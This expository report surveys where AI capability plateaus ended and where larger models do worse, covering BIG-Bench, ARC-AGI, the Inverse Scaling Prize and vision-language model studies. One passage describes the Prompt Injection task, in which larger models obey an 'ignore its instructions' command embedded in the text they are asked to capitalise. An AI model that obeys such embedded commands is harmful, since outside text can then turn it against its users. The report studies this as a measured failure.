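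PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models were still close to guessing. These included naming a film from emoji, solving cryptic crossword clues, spotting anachronisms and answering questions in Persian. But this PaLM was the smallest of the three by parameters, and it used the least training compute:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) |
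|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 62 billion | 780 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM did better because it had better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and a better design, for example in how it splits numbers into digits, but they ran no experiment to separate these causes. The amount of data may have mattered too, because PaLM was trained on 2.6 times as many tokens as GPT-3. But it was trained on only 16% more than LaMDA, so quantity is a weak explanation for the gap between those two.

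Just before PaLM, the flat list would have had 87 tasks, made up of these 45 and the 42 on which a PaLM model was the first to beat chance. PaLM ended 48% of those plateaus in one generation. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* reports that 3 of the 42 tasks needed only the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, 14 needed the 62-billion version and 25 the 540-billion version. The two smaller versions used less training compute than the largest GPT-3, so 17 of the 42 plateaus, or 40%, ended without more compute than GPT-3 had used.

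### Writing out the steps

Six of the 45 tasks got a systematic follow-up because they became part of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks that Suzgun and others selected in 2022. The six are tracking shuffled objects, web of lies, navigate, multistep arithmetic, formal fallacies and translation error detection.

Many of these tasks require combining several steps to reach an answer. In tracking shuffled objects, for example, Anna might start with a red ball, Ben with a blue one and Cara with a green one. Anna and Ben swap, then Ben and Cara swap, and the model must say which ball Cara has. The answer is red, but no single sentence states it. In web of lies, the model must follow a chain of people who say that other people lie or tell the truth. Navigate involves working out whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point, and multistep arithmetic involves calculating the value of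 a long nested expression.

A language model that answers immediately can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, because it has a fixed number of layers. Wei and colleagues note that a problem with l sequential steps might need a model with at least on the order of l layers. Chain of thought lets a model solve such problems without more layers. For example, when a task involves people swapping objects, the model can write down who holds what after each swap and read it back, so it has to work out only one swap at a time.

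*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's Codex beat the average human rater on 17 of the 23 tasks once its prompt contained examples with written reasoning (chain of thought). No earlier model had done so on any of them when asked for the answer directly. Codex received no new training for this, so the gain came from elicitation. But scale was still necessary, because in the experiments Wei and colleagues reviewed, chain of thought beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 operations.

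Rewording the instruction could end the plateau on one task and do nothing for a similar one. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* describes using a language model to search for better instructions and testing them on questions kept out of the search. On navigate, where guessing scores 50%, PaLM 2-L scored 37.5% with no instruction, 62.0% with "Let's think step by step" and 75.0% with the best instruction found. On formal fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid, the search raised PaLM 2-L's score only from 59.0% to 64.0%. Another Google model, text-bison, stayed between 16.5% and 18.5% on multistep arithmetic with all four instructions tried.

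By early 2025, leading models averaged over 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, with near-perfect scores on many of the tasks, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025). The average doesn't show that models solved all six flat tasks, since failing one of the 23 tasks completely would lower it by only 4.3 points.

### Harder versions of the same tasks

Kazemi and colleagues, mostly at Google, replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that needs a similar skill. The new multistep arithmetic task uses invented operations that the prompt defines, and the new shuffled objects task uses much longer texts. They made the tasks harder until two reference models from Google's Gemini family both scored below 70% on every task. Low scores on the new benchmark are therefore partly a result of its design, but the differences between models are still informative.

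| Harder task (the flat task it replaced) | Chance | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Shuffled objects | 14.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 49.5 |
| Web of lies | 5.5 | 12.0 | 21.0 | 14.5 | 43.0 |
| Spatial reasoning (navigate) | 5.2 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 | 48.5 |
| Zebra puzzles (formal fallacies) | 15.4 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 67.5 |
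| Linguini (translation errors) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 15.5 | 17.0 |

Scores are percentages. The larger Gemma 3 model has almost seven times as many parameters as the smaller one but did barely better on arithmetic and shuffled objects. OpenAI trained o3-mini to reason at length before answering, and it did far better than the company's GPT-4o on every task except Linguini, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar languages. In effect, Kazemi and colleagues had recreated some of the old plateaus with harder tasks, and training models to reason overcame most of them.

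Not every reasoning model managed this. DeepSeek R1 scored 46.5% on arithmetic but only 6.0% on shuffled objects, which is below chance. Scores below chance mostly came from models whose text degenerated before they reached an answer, so these scores partly measure how long a model can write coherently.

The same comparison suggests where plateaus might last longer. Reasoning training helped most with counting, planning, arithmetic and algorithms, and least with humour, sarcasm, common sense and causation. GPT-4o beat o3-mini at detecting sarcasm, 38.5% to 24.0%. On questions about causes, seven models, from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to o3-mini, all scored between 51.5% and 54.5%, where chance is 38%. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning helped there, although some of the questions concern causal judgements on which people may disagree, which would limit any model's score.

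These results are from early 2025, and leading models have changed a great deal since. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still describes the strongest models' scores on the benchmark as modest, but gives no figures.

### The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus

The task with the best-documented later history is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In BIG-Bench, models received the grids as text.

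Several generations of larger models hardly helped. Scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on questions that the organisers had not published, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing per run. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. The plateau thus ended when developers changed the training and let the model compute for longer before answering.

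Leading models have since saturated this first version, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists ten entries between June and November 2026 tied at 98.5%. When so many different models stop at the same score, the remaining errors probably come from the questions or the scoring.

Much of this progress may not have required large scale. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 5% of a different set. But the network can only do ARC puzzles, and it scored 7% on the next version of the benchmark. Its results showed that the puzzles did not need a huge network, but they did not indicate when general models would solve them.

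ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its rules are harder to find. As recently as March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) described leading models as close to human level on the first version but much weaker on its successors. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Smaller systems improved too. In the foundation's annual competition, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Another entry, described in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an openly available Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another stage checked and revised the results. Frieder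 credits the combination of many such choices rather than any single one.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written shortly before the release, calls this the first major change of format since 2019 and lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the games would require. People could solve every game, but the first scores of leading models, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%.

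This plateau lasted only a few months. *Tycho* (2026) tracks the best official result under the standard test conditions:

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | by March 2026 | 0.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by June 2026 | 1.52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% |

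Part of the early failure came from the test conditions. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condensing long histories. These changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. For GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, the equivalent change raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 has since reached 100% in such a setup. Better models also raised scores, from 0.51% to 81.2% under the unchanged standard conditions.

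GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which knew the benchmark well, had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

Weaker models still score near zero on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.44%, though they were released nine days apart. On ARC-AGI-1, the same two models score 89.0% and 96.5%. Anyone who had tested only small models in autumn 2026 would have concluded that ARC-AGI-3 scores were still flat.

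### How many of the plateaus ended

Eight of the 45 tasks have follow-up results that are relevant here, and models clearly beat chance on seven of them.

| Outcome | Task | Later result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | ARC | 98.5% (2026) | reasoning training, more computing per answer |
| Improved, probably solved | multistep arithmetic | 73.0% on a harder version (2025) | reasoning training |
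| Improved, probably solved | tracking shuffled objects | 49.5% on a harder version (2025) | chain of thought, then reasoning training |
| Improved, probably solved | web of lies | 43.0% on a harder version (2025) | chain of thought, then reasoning training |
| Improved, probably solved | navigate | 75.0% (2023) | newer model, better instruction |
| Improved, probably solved | formal fallacies | 64.0% (2023) | newer model, better instruction |
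| Improved | cycled letters | 37.9% on a similar test (2020) | 100 examples in the prompt |
| Unclear | translation errors | part of an average above 90% (2025) | not known |
| Still failed | none of these eight | | |
| Not traced | the other 37 | | |

Five tasks are marked "probably solved" because they are all part of BIG-Bench Hard, where the average score is high. The other 37, marked "not traced", may have been retested. They include sudoku, checkmate in one, the Python challenge and the database queries. There is good indirect evidence for a few of them. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own Python programs to search for routes and predict the movements of guards while playing ARC-AGI-3, so it is hard to believe that models still perform at chance on the Python task. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about graphs, and such a model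 could presumably handle BIG-Bench's word problems on sets and graphs. There is no comparable evidence here for chess. Models in 2022 were already getting steadily better at following the state of a chess game, but none could find a checkmate in one move.

Seven out of eight is too optimistic an estimate for the whole list, because researchers did not choose tasks for follow-up at random. Six of the eight come from BIG-Bench Hard, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* gives the rules for choosing its tasks.

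According to that 2023 paper, the selection left out tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human baseline or a complicated scoring rule, as well as any task on which a model had already beaten the average human rater. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the same filters. These filters favour tasks with clear answers that people can get right, which are probably easier for developers to improve on. The earlier comparison avoids this bias because Wei and colleagues sorted all of BIG-Bench after PaLM's results came in. Its figure of 48% covers a single generation of models, and a forecaster can use it as a more cautious base rate.

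Leaked questions are a smaller problem. BIG-Bench has been public since 2022, so later models may have seen some of its answers in training, which could have inflated the average of more than 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. Leaks can't explain the 73.0% on arithmetic with newly invented operations, or the 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that the organisers kept private. BIG-Bench Hard also had other weaknesses that raise scores. Kazemi and colleagues found that in its task on geometric shapes, a drawing with three line commands was always a triangle, so a model could answer those questions correctly without picturing anything.

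The follow-ups are also uneven across the kinds of task, covering five of the 15 puzzles, games and mathematical tasks but only one of the 12 that involve judging passages of text, and that one result is unclear. The methods that ended the other plateaus, chain of thought and reasoning training, help least with such judgements. Results on the puzzles are therefore a poor guide to whether models have improved at recognising condescension or telling real text from fake.

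## Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. Unlike a plateau, this decline suggests that further scaling would hurt performance, but scores can also recover in still larger models. A forecaster therefore needs to know why scores fall and how often they recover.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Much of the evidence comes from a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Entrants submitted sets of at least 300 questions, along with plots of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models did on them. The organisers then tried the questions on other models, including private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task couldn't win just because of a quirk in GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations.

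Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. All were third prizes, because no task showed convincingly enough that failing it would matter in the real world. The organisers paid people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the intended ones at least 98% of the time. This check was necessary because marking right answers as wrong can also produce inverse scaling.

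Since the entrants were looking for failures, the winners show that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is. McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- Strong prior: the model follows text it has memorised instead of its instructions. In Memo Trap, it must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the quotation ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to write "fonder".
- Unwanted imitation: the model copies mistakes that people make in its training text. In Modus Tollens, it reads that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It must say whether it follows that he has no pet. It does follow, but larger models tended to say no, and people often get such inferences wrong too.
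- Distractor task: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one. NeQA asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options, and larger models lean towards "dog".
- Misleading examples: the worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In every example, the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The final question describes a bad bet that happened to win, and larger models approve of it.

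The evidence for unwanted imitation is the weakest, because Modus Tollens is the only winning task in that group and the right answer to every question in it is "Yes". A model that starts to favour "No" for any reason will drop from 100% to 0%, whatever it has learned about logic.

It is also doubtful whether these categories can predict which scores will fall. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. Scores on Memo Trap, Hindsight Neglect and another winning task, Pattern Match Suppression, fell as the models were trained on more text, and fell faster in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues had put these three tasks in three different categories, and other tasks in the same categories showed no clear decline. On Resisting Correction, which requires copying a sentence exactly,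 including its mistake, only the largest model got worse, after being among the best. Following one model through training keeps its size and design fixed, so these declines are good evidence that more training data alone can lower a score.

### The rerun on a larger model

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests, with the original prompts and scoring rules, on versions of Google's PaLM with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly five times as many as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance still fell on four of the 11 tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

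| Task | Proposed cause | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction: copy a sentence, mistakes included | strong prior | U-shaped, ends below the smallest model | not reported |
| Memo Trap: change the end of a famous phrase | strong prior | U-shaped, ends below the smallest model | below chance |
| Redefine: use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | strong prior | inverse | not reported |
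| Prompt Injection: ignore commands inside the text | strong prior | inverse | not reported |
| Modus Tollens: judge a logical inference | unwanted imitation | U-shaped, ends below the smallest model | nearly perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a repeating pattern | distractor task | inverse | mixed |
| NeQA: answer negated questions | distractor task | U-shaped, ends below the smallest model | not reported |
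| Sig Figs: round to significant figures | distractor task | U-shaped, strong recovery | not reported |
| Into the Unknown: pick the fact that adds information | distractor task | inverse | good |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet, not its outcome | misleading examples | U-shaped, strong recovery | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after repetitive examples | misleading examples | improves | nearly perfect |

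PaLM recovered strongly on only two of the six tasks where its scaling was U-shaped. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The largest model also did worse than the small ones on Modus Tollens. On NeQA, even the best model scored about as well as guessing.

The GPT-4 results, from 2023, are more encouraging. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. But on Memo Trap, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training details, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the change came from scale. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and models that reason before answering have since solved much harder logic and arithmetic problems, so current ones can presumably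 do Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra. Their performance on Memo Trap is harder to predict, because it tests whether a model can avoid repeating a familiar phrase rather than whether it can reason.

### Why a score can fall and then rise

Wei and colleagues suggest that each of the 11 tasks contains a distractor task. A small model can do neither the distractor nor the real task, so it guesses. A medium-sized model can do the distractor, which leads it to wrong answers. A large model can do the real task and ignore the distractor.

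A simple formula shows how this produces a U. Suppose each question has two options, and a model does the real task on a share t of the questions, does the distractor on a share d, and guesses on the rest. It gets the first group right, the second group wrong and half of the others right, so

accuracy = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

A small model with t = d = 0 scores 50%. If a medium-sized model has t = 0.1 and d = 0.7, it scores 20%, and a large one with t = 0.8 and d = 0.1 scores 85%. The medium-sized model scores worst even though it can do something the small one can't. A score well below chance is therefore a sign that a model has learned something relevant and is applying it wrongly. If t and d stay equal as they grow, accuracy stays flat at 50%.

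The account fits NeQA well, since a model has to know what a beagle is to get the question wrong so consistently. But Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did no experiment to test it. They note that measuring a model on the distractor alone would not settle whether the account is right, because the distractor can also be a step in the real task. The account also doesn't show at what scale performance will start to improve. PaLM got worse up to 540 billion parameters on Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown, both of which McKenzie and colleagues class as distractor tasks, yet GPT-4 did well on Into the Unknown.

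McKenzie and colleagues expected performance to improve again with scale where a distractor or misleading examples had caused the decline, because a more capable model could identify the intended task. They were less sure about declines caused by strong priors. A larger model might learn when to follow the prompt instead of repeating memorised text, but training also rewards it for memorising its data better.

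### What one example and chain of thought changed

If models fail because they do the wrong task, showing them the right one should help. Wei and colleagues added a single solved example to each prompt. Of the four tasks that still showed inverse scaling, Redefine became flat and the other three became U-shaped. The 540-billion-parameter model improved on all four, but on six of the ten tasks that were now flat or U-shaped, it still did worse than the 1-billion-parameter model or not much better.

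Adding chain-of-thought reasoning to the example had a larger effect than the example alone. Scores on Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression, NeQA and Redefine then rose with model size, though the Redefine curve rose mainly because small models did worse with chain of thought than without it. On Modus Tollens, models of every size scored almost perfectly, so the curve was flat. On Memo Trap, chain of thought helped all but the smallest model, but the largest model scored slightly lower than the next largest.

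These gains show that the larger models already had much of the necessary ability. However, the researchers wrote the reasoning for each task by hand, knowing which mistake they wanted to prevent, and ordinary users rarely do that. McKenzie and colleagues found that giving models up to 72 examples improved the trend on most tasks but made every model worse on Sig Figs.

### Gains that later reverse

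Performance can also improve with scale at first and then decline, as it does on Prompt Injection. In this task, the model must capitalise a series of sentences without obeying any instructions they contain. The last sentence tells it to ignore its instructions and list the Seven Dwarves, but the model should capitalise that sentence too.

The smallest models couldn't follow the pattern at all. Performance improved up to about 10^21 operations of training compute and then got worse in every model family, because larger models began to obey the inserted command. Versions tuned to follow instructions or please human raters did worst at large sizes. Anyone who had stopped measuring at 10^21 operations would have predicted further progress.

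McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling. They scored the task by loss, so part of the decline could come from larger models being more confident in the same wrong answers. But the explanation is plausible, because the ability to obey commands improves with scale. McKenzie and colleagues expected larger models to remain vulnerable to this kind of attack unless developers trained them to tell instructions apart from other text.

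### Vision-language models

The prize tasks were built to make models fail, but Saxena and colleagues looked for inverse scaling in eight ordinary benchmarks. They tested 19 vision-language models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2). Each model answered 29,386 questions without reasoning first.

The analysis covered every pair of models within a family on every type of question. For each comparison, the smaller model's lead was the number of questions that only it got right minus the number that only the larger model got right. A lead of at least five, on a set of at least 20 questions, counted as inverse scaling. This occurred in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), while the larger model was ahead in 74.8%.

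BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception tasks that often involve several images, had the highest rate, at 14.4%. The rate was 2.3% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures. On one BLINK task, choosing the missing piece of a picture, Qwen3-VL scored 84% with 4 billion parameters and 62% with 32 billion.

In some of the strongest cases, however, the smaller model scored at about chance. One BLINK task asks whether a camera moved left or right between two pictures. When Saxena and colleagues reran it, the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL both scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 24.1%. Reversing the order of the options raised that only to 28.6%, so a habit of picking the first or second option can't explain the low score. The larger model probably picks up some information about the movement and interprets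 it backwards, as the distractor account would predict. The 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 also scored near chance at picking the one real photograph out of four, with 23.5% where guessing gives 25%. A version with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, scored 2.3%.

A decline across a few model sizes can also reverse at larger ones. Saxena and colleagues point out that in Alibaba's own results for Qwen3-VL, accuracy on the counting benchmark CountBench falls from 88.4% at 2 billion parameters to 84.9% at 4 billion and 80.5% at 8 billion. But the 32-billion version scores 94.9%. Versions of the three smaller models that reason before answering improve with size, from 84.1% to 89.4% and 91.5%.

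### How many of the 375 cases are real

With more than 10,000 comparisons, some smaller models will come out ahead by luck. Saxena and colleagues used a test that counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of these. A 5–0 win for the smaller model would then have a probability of 3%, so it is fairly strong evidence that the smaller model is better. A 20–15 win is weak evidence despite the same five-question lead, because the smaller model would do at least that well by luck about 25% of the time.

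Of the 375 cases, 133 had a p-value below 0.05 before any correction. No lead smaller than five can reach that level, so these are the only such results in all 10,434 comparisons. If the two models in every pair had been equally good, chance could have produced up to about 520 such results. Larger models are usually better, so the number due to chance must be lower, but the count of 133 doesn't show how many are genuine. The researchers also chose the 375 cases using the same answers they then tested, which makes the p-values look stronger than they are.

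After correction for all 10,434 comparisons, the larger model is significantly worse in 16. By the same test in the other direction, it is significantly better in 2,478. The 16 cases are good evidence that inverse scaling occurs in ordinary benchmarks, but it is much rarer than the figure of 375 suggests.

Some weaker cases are better supported because they appear in several families. Smaller models beat larger ones on the camera-movement task in all four families, and on 12 other types of question in three. But the declines rarely extend across a whole family. When the researchers compared the smallest and largest model in each family, the smaller one led by five or more in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Most cases are therefore drops in score between particular versions, which can differ in more than size.

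Saxena and colleagues then retested both models in every case with chain of thought. The smaller model kept a lead of at least five in 96 cases, and the larger model took a lead of that size in 101. Some of this change would be likely on any retest, because the researchers had selected the cases for their large gaps. The smaller model also lost accuracy in 251 cases, so the larger model's improvement explains only part of the change.

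The smaller model's advantage survived in 42.1% of the BLINK cases and 48.6% of those from MME, a set of yes-or-no questions that mostly test recognition, but in only 7.6% of those from the main MMMU test. The median initial lead was seven questions in both the MME and MMMU cases, so the MME leads did not last longer merely because they started larger. Chain of thought may help a model use what it has recognised in a picture without helping it recognise more, though the study did not test this explanation.

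### Answer length and reasoning length

Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that large language models sometimes do worse than small ones because they write too much. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five text benchmarks. On 115 of these problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 points.

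Hakim retested seven models on these 115 problems with three kinds of prompt. With ordinary prompts, the large models scored 40.2% and the small ones 84.4%. When the prompt asked for a brief answer, the large models rose to 66.5% and the small ones fell to about 81%. The ranking reversed on the problems from two benchmarks, with large models going from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead on the school mathematics set GSM8K, and from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead on science questions from MMLU.

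The reversals are weak evidence, because they rest on 13 and 11 problems. Hakim also picked the problems because large models did badly on them, so a change of prompt had more room to help those models than to hurt them. The paper refers to 11 models with at least 70 billion parameters, but its list contains only four, all from Meta's Llama family. If the list is right, one wrong answer changes the large models' average on a problem by 25 percentage points, so gaps can easily arise by chance.

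Scoring may also account for part of the improvement. The scoring program cut responses off at 512 tokens and marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a clear answer. The brief prompts for multiple-choice questions asked for the letter of the answer, while the ordinary prompts did not. Some of the large models' gains could therefore come from answers that were easier for the program to read. Still, a gain of 26 points is large, and the experiment would be worth repeating on all 1,485 problems.

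Hakim's results and those of Saxena and colleagues are both consistent with some reasoning being better than none and too much being harmful. Saxena and colleagues found that chain of thought helps larger vision-language models when compared with prompts that ask for the answer alone. Hakim's advice to write less comes from a comparison with prompts that set no limit on length. Hakim also tested prompts that asked for the answer alone, and the large models scored 61.7% with them, less than with a brief explanation.

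In 2025, Gema and others built tasks on which reasoning models became less accurate the longer they reasoned, as Saxena and colleagues recount. The model stays the same and only the computing used per answer grows, so this is not inverse scaling in parameters, data or training compute. Because the researchers designed the tasks to produce the effect, their results show that it can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use. The results still give forecasters a reason not to assume that longer reasoning will improve every capability that stays flat as models grow.

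## Visual perception and spatial tasks compared across model sizes

Studies that give the same test to vision-language models of different sizes seem to contradict each other. Three conclude that reasoning improves as models grow but perception hardly does, whereas Zhao and colleagues found higher error floors for reasoning than for perception. This matters to forecasters because, if perception stops improving, developers may have to change how models take in images. If reasoning stops improving instead, longer chains of thought might be enough, as they were for several of the language tasks that were flat in 2022.

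### Twelve abilities that children acquire

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions about images and videos. The researchers tested 230 models on it, using 11 prompts. The questions cover 12 abilities, which the researchers ordered by the age at which children acquire them, following the psychologist Jean Piaget. The first five abilities in the table below develop in infancy, the next four in childhood and the last three from about age 11.

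For each ability, the researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy against the number of parameters. On seven of the nine earlier abilities, models gained significantly less from size than on the three late ones. On one of those seven, perspective-taking, larger models did worse.

| Ability | What it involves | Gain with model size | People (%) | Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
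| Boundary | where one object ends and another begins | little or none | 85.7 | 79.6 |
| Continuity | a partly hidden object is still one object | little or none | 78.9 | 64.5 |
| Permanence | a hidden object still exists | little or none | 88.1 | 43.4 |
| Spatiality | where objects are relative to each other | little or none | 75.6 | 62.8 |
| Perceptual constancy | a distant object only looks smaller | larger | 90.7 | 85.3 |
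| Intuitive physics | how objects fall and move | little or none | 91.5 | 59.1 |
| Perspective-taking | what someone else can see | negative | 92.0 | 28.9 |
| Conservation | pouring water doesn't change its amount | little or none | 88.9 | 81.7 |
| Hierarchy | all roses are flowers, but not the reverse | larger | 71.9 | 68.2 |
| Intentionality | what someone is trying to do | larger | 82.0 | 80.5 |
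| Mechanical reasoning | how a mechanism works | larger | 87.7 | 85.7 |
| Tool use | which object would serve a purpose | larger | 91.9 | 98.0 |

Models can score well on a task even when their scores improve little with size. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored fairly close to people on boundaries and conservation, although models in general gained little from size on either. It scored far below people on perspective-taking, permanence and intuitive physics.

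These slopes are weaker evidence than a comparison within one model family, because they pool models from many developers, and differences in training can easily outweigh differences in size. On tool use, for example, LLaVA-NeXT scored 46.2% with 72 billion parameters, while Pixtral scored 96.9% with 12 billion.

The decline in perspective-taking is especially doubtful. The researchers suspect that larger models rely more on their own viewpoint. But in the detailed scores they published for 30 models, seven open models scored 54% to 84% on perspective-taking and only 24% to 35% on intentionality. The other 23 scored 25% to 56% on perspective-taking and 51% to 88% on intentionality. The seven come from several developers and range from 7 to 78 billion parameters. It is hard to see why such different models would share this pattern, so the split may come from how the researchers collected or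 scored the answers. Such a problem could also have distorted the slopes.

Part of the deficit comes from how the models are prompted. Adding a short description of the concept behind the question raised average accuracy by more than six points, though most other prompts didn't help. Models trained to reason at length did no better or worse than ordinary versions of the same models on 10 of the 12 abilities, and did significantly worse on perspective-taking.

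### Concept hacking

A model can also answer a question about a picture correctly without understanding the picture, because it has seen many similar ones. Li, Gao and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with a method they call concept hacking, in which they altered the pictures in 45 of their questions to reverse the correct answers.

One question is about a bridge that stretches out to sea. In the original picture, the bridge has a constant width and only looks narrower in the distance. In the altered picture, the bridge actually tapers, and everything else is the same. A model that has learned to treat such pictures as illusions will answer "constant width" both times, which is wrong for the altered picture. GPT-4o did this, and explained that the tapering bridge's converging lines create an illusion of decreasing width.

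| Original picture | Altered picture | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | the model understands the concept |
| right | wrong | it relies on a shortcut |
| wrong | right | it applies a mistaken idea, such as that distant objects really are thinner |
| wrong | wrong | it lacks the concept |

A single pair is weak evidence about a model, because a model guessing between two options would land in each row a quarter of the time. Accuracy over many pairs is more informative. Chance is about 50% here, and as on the inverse-scaling tasks, accuracy well below chance on either set of pictures suggests that the model is consistently choosing the wrong answer rather than guessing.

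Some models scored below chance on the original pictures and well on the altered ones, while others, including GPT-4o, did the opposite. Most models beat chance on both sets but scored lower than people, and almost none did equally well on both.

Li, Gao and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts or keep their deficits, instead of coming to understand the concepts. Their evidence for the role of size is thin, because they also report that susceptibility to the altered pictures had no simple relation to size and that many of the models that relied on shortcuts were small and weak. With 45 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is up to seven points, which is too large to compare neighbouring sizes. The method is still useful to forecasters because it shows that a rising curve can be misleading too. If larger models have only learned more about what typical pictures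 look like, their gains may disappear on unusual ones.

### Different sizes of the same family

Comparing models within a family avoids some of the problems of pooling. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 500 multiple-choice questions on ten tasks that need little knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle, reading a clock, fitting jigsaw pieces and finding a hidden shape. Three children aged six or seven averaged 95.3%.

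| Family | Score by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 34.3% (4 billion), 38.6% (8 billion), 36.3% (30 billion) |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.7% (4 billion), 30.3% (8 billion), 34.1% (14 billion), 33.8% (38 billion) |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 23.8% (8 billion), 30.1% (72 billion), 29.8% (110 billion) |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-VL performs best at 8 billion parameters. They suggest that the language component of larger models is too strong and produces plausible answers that don't match the picture. Models did make mistakes like this, such as failing to count the extra leg of a five-legged cat.

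But the peak is weak evidence. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so a drop of 2.3 points could easily be chance. The 30-billion-parameter version is also a mixture-of-experts model that activates only about 3 billion parameters at a time, which makes it the smallest of the three by active parameters, and it scored between the other two. InternVL3.5 is a better example of a plateau, because its score rose by only two points while its nominal size grew almost tenfold.

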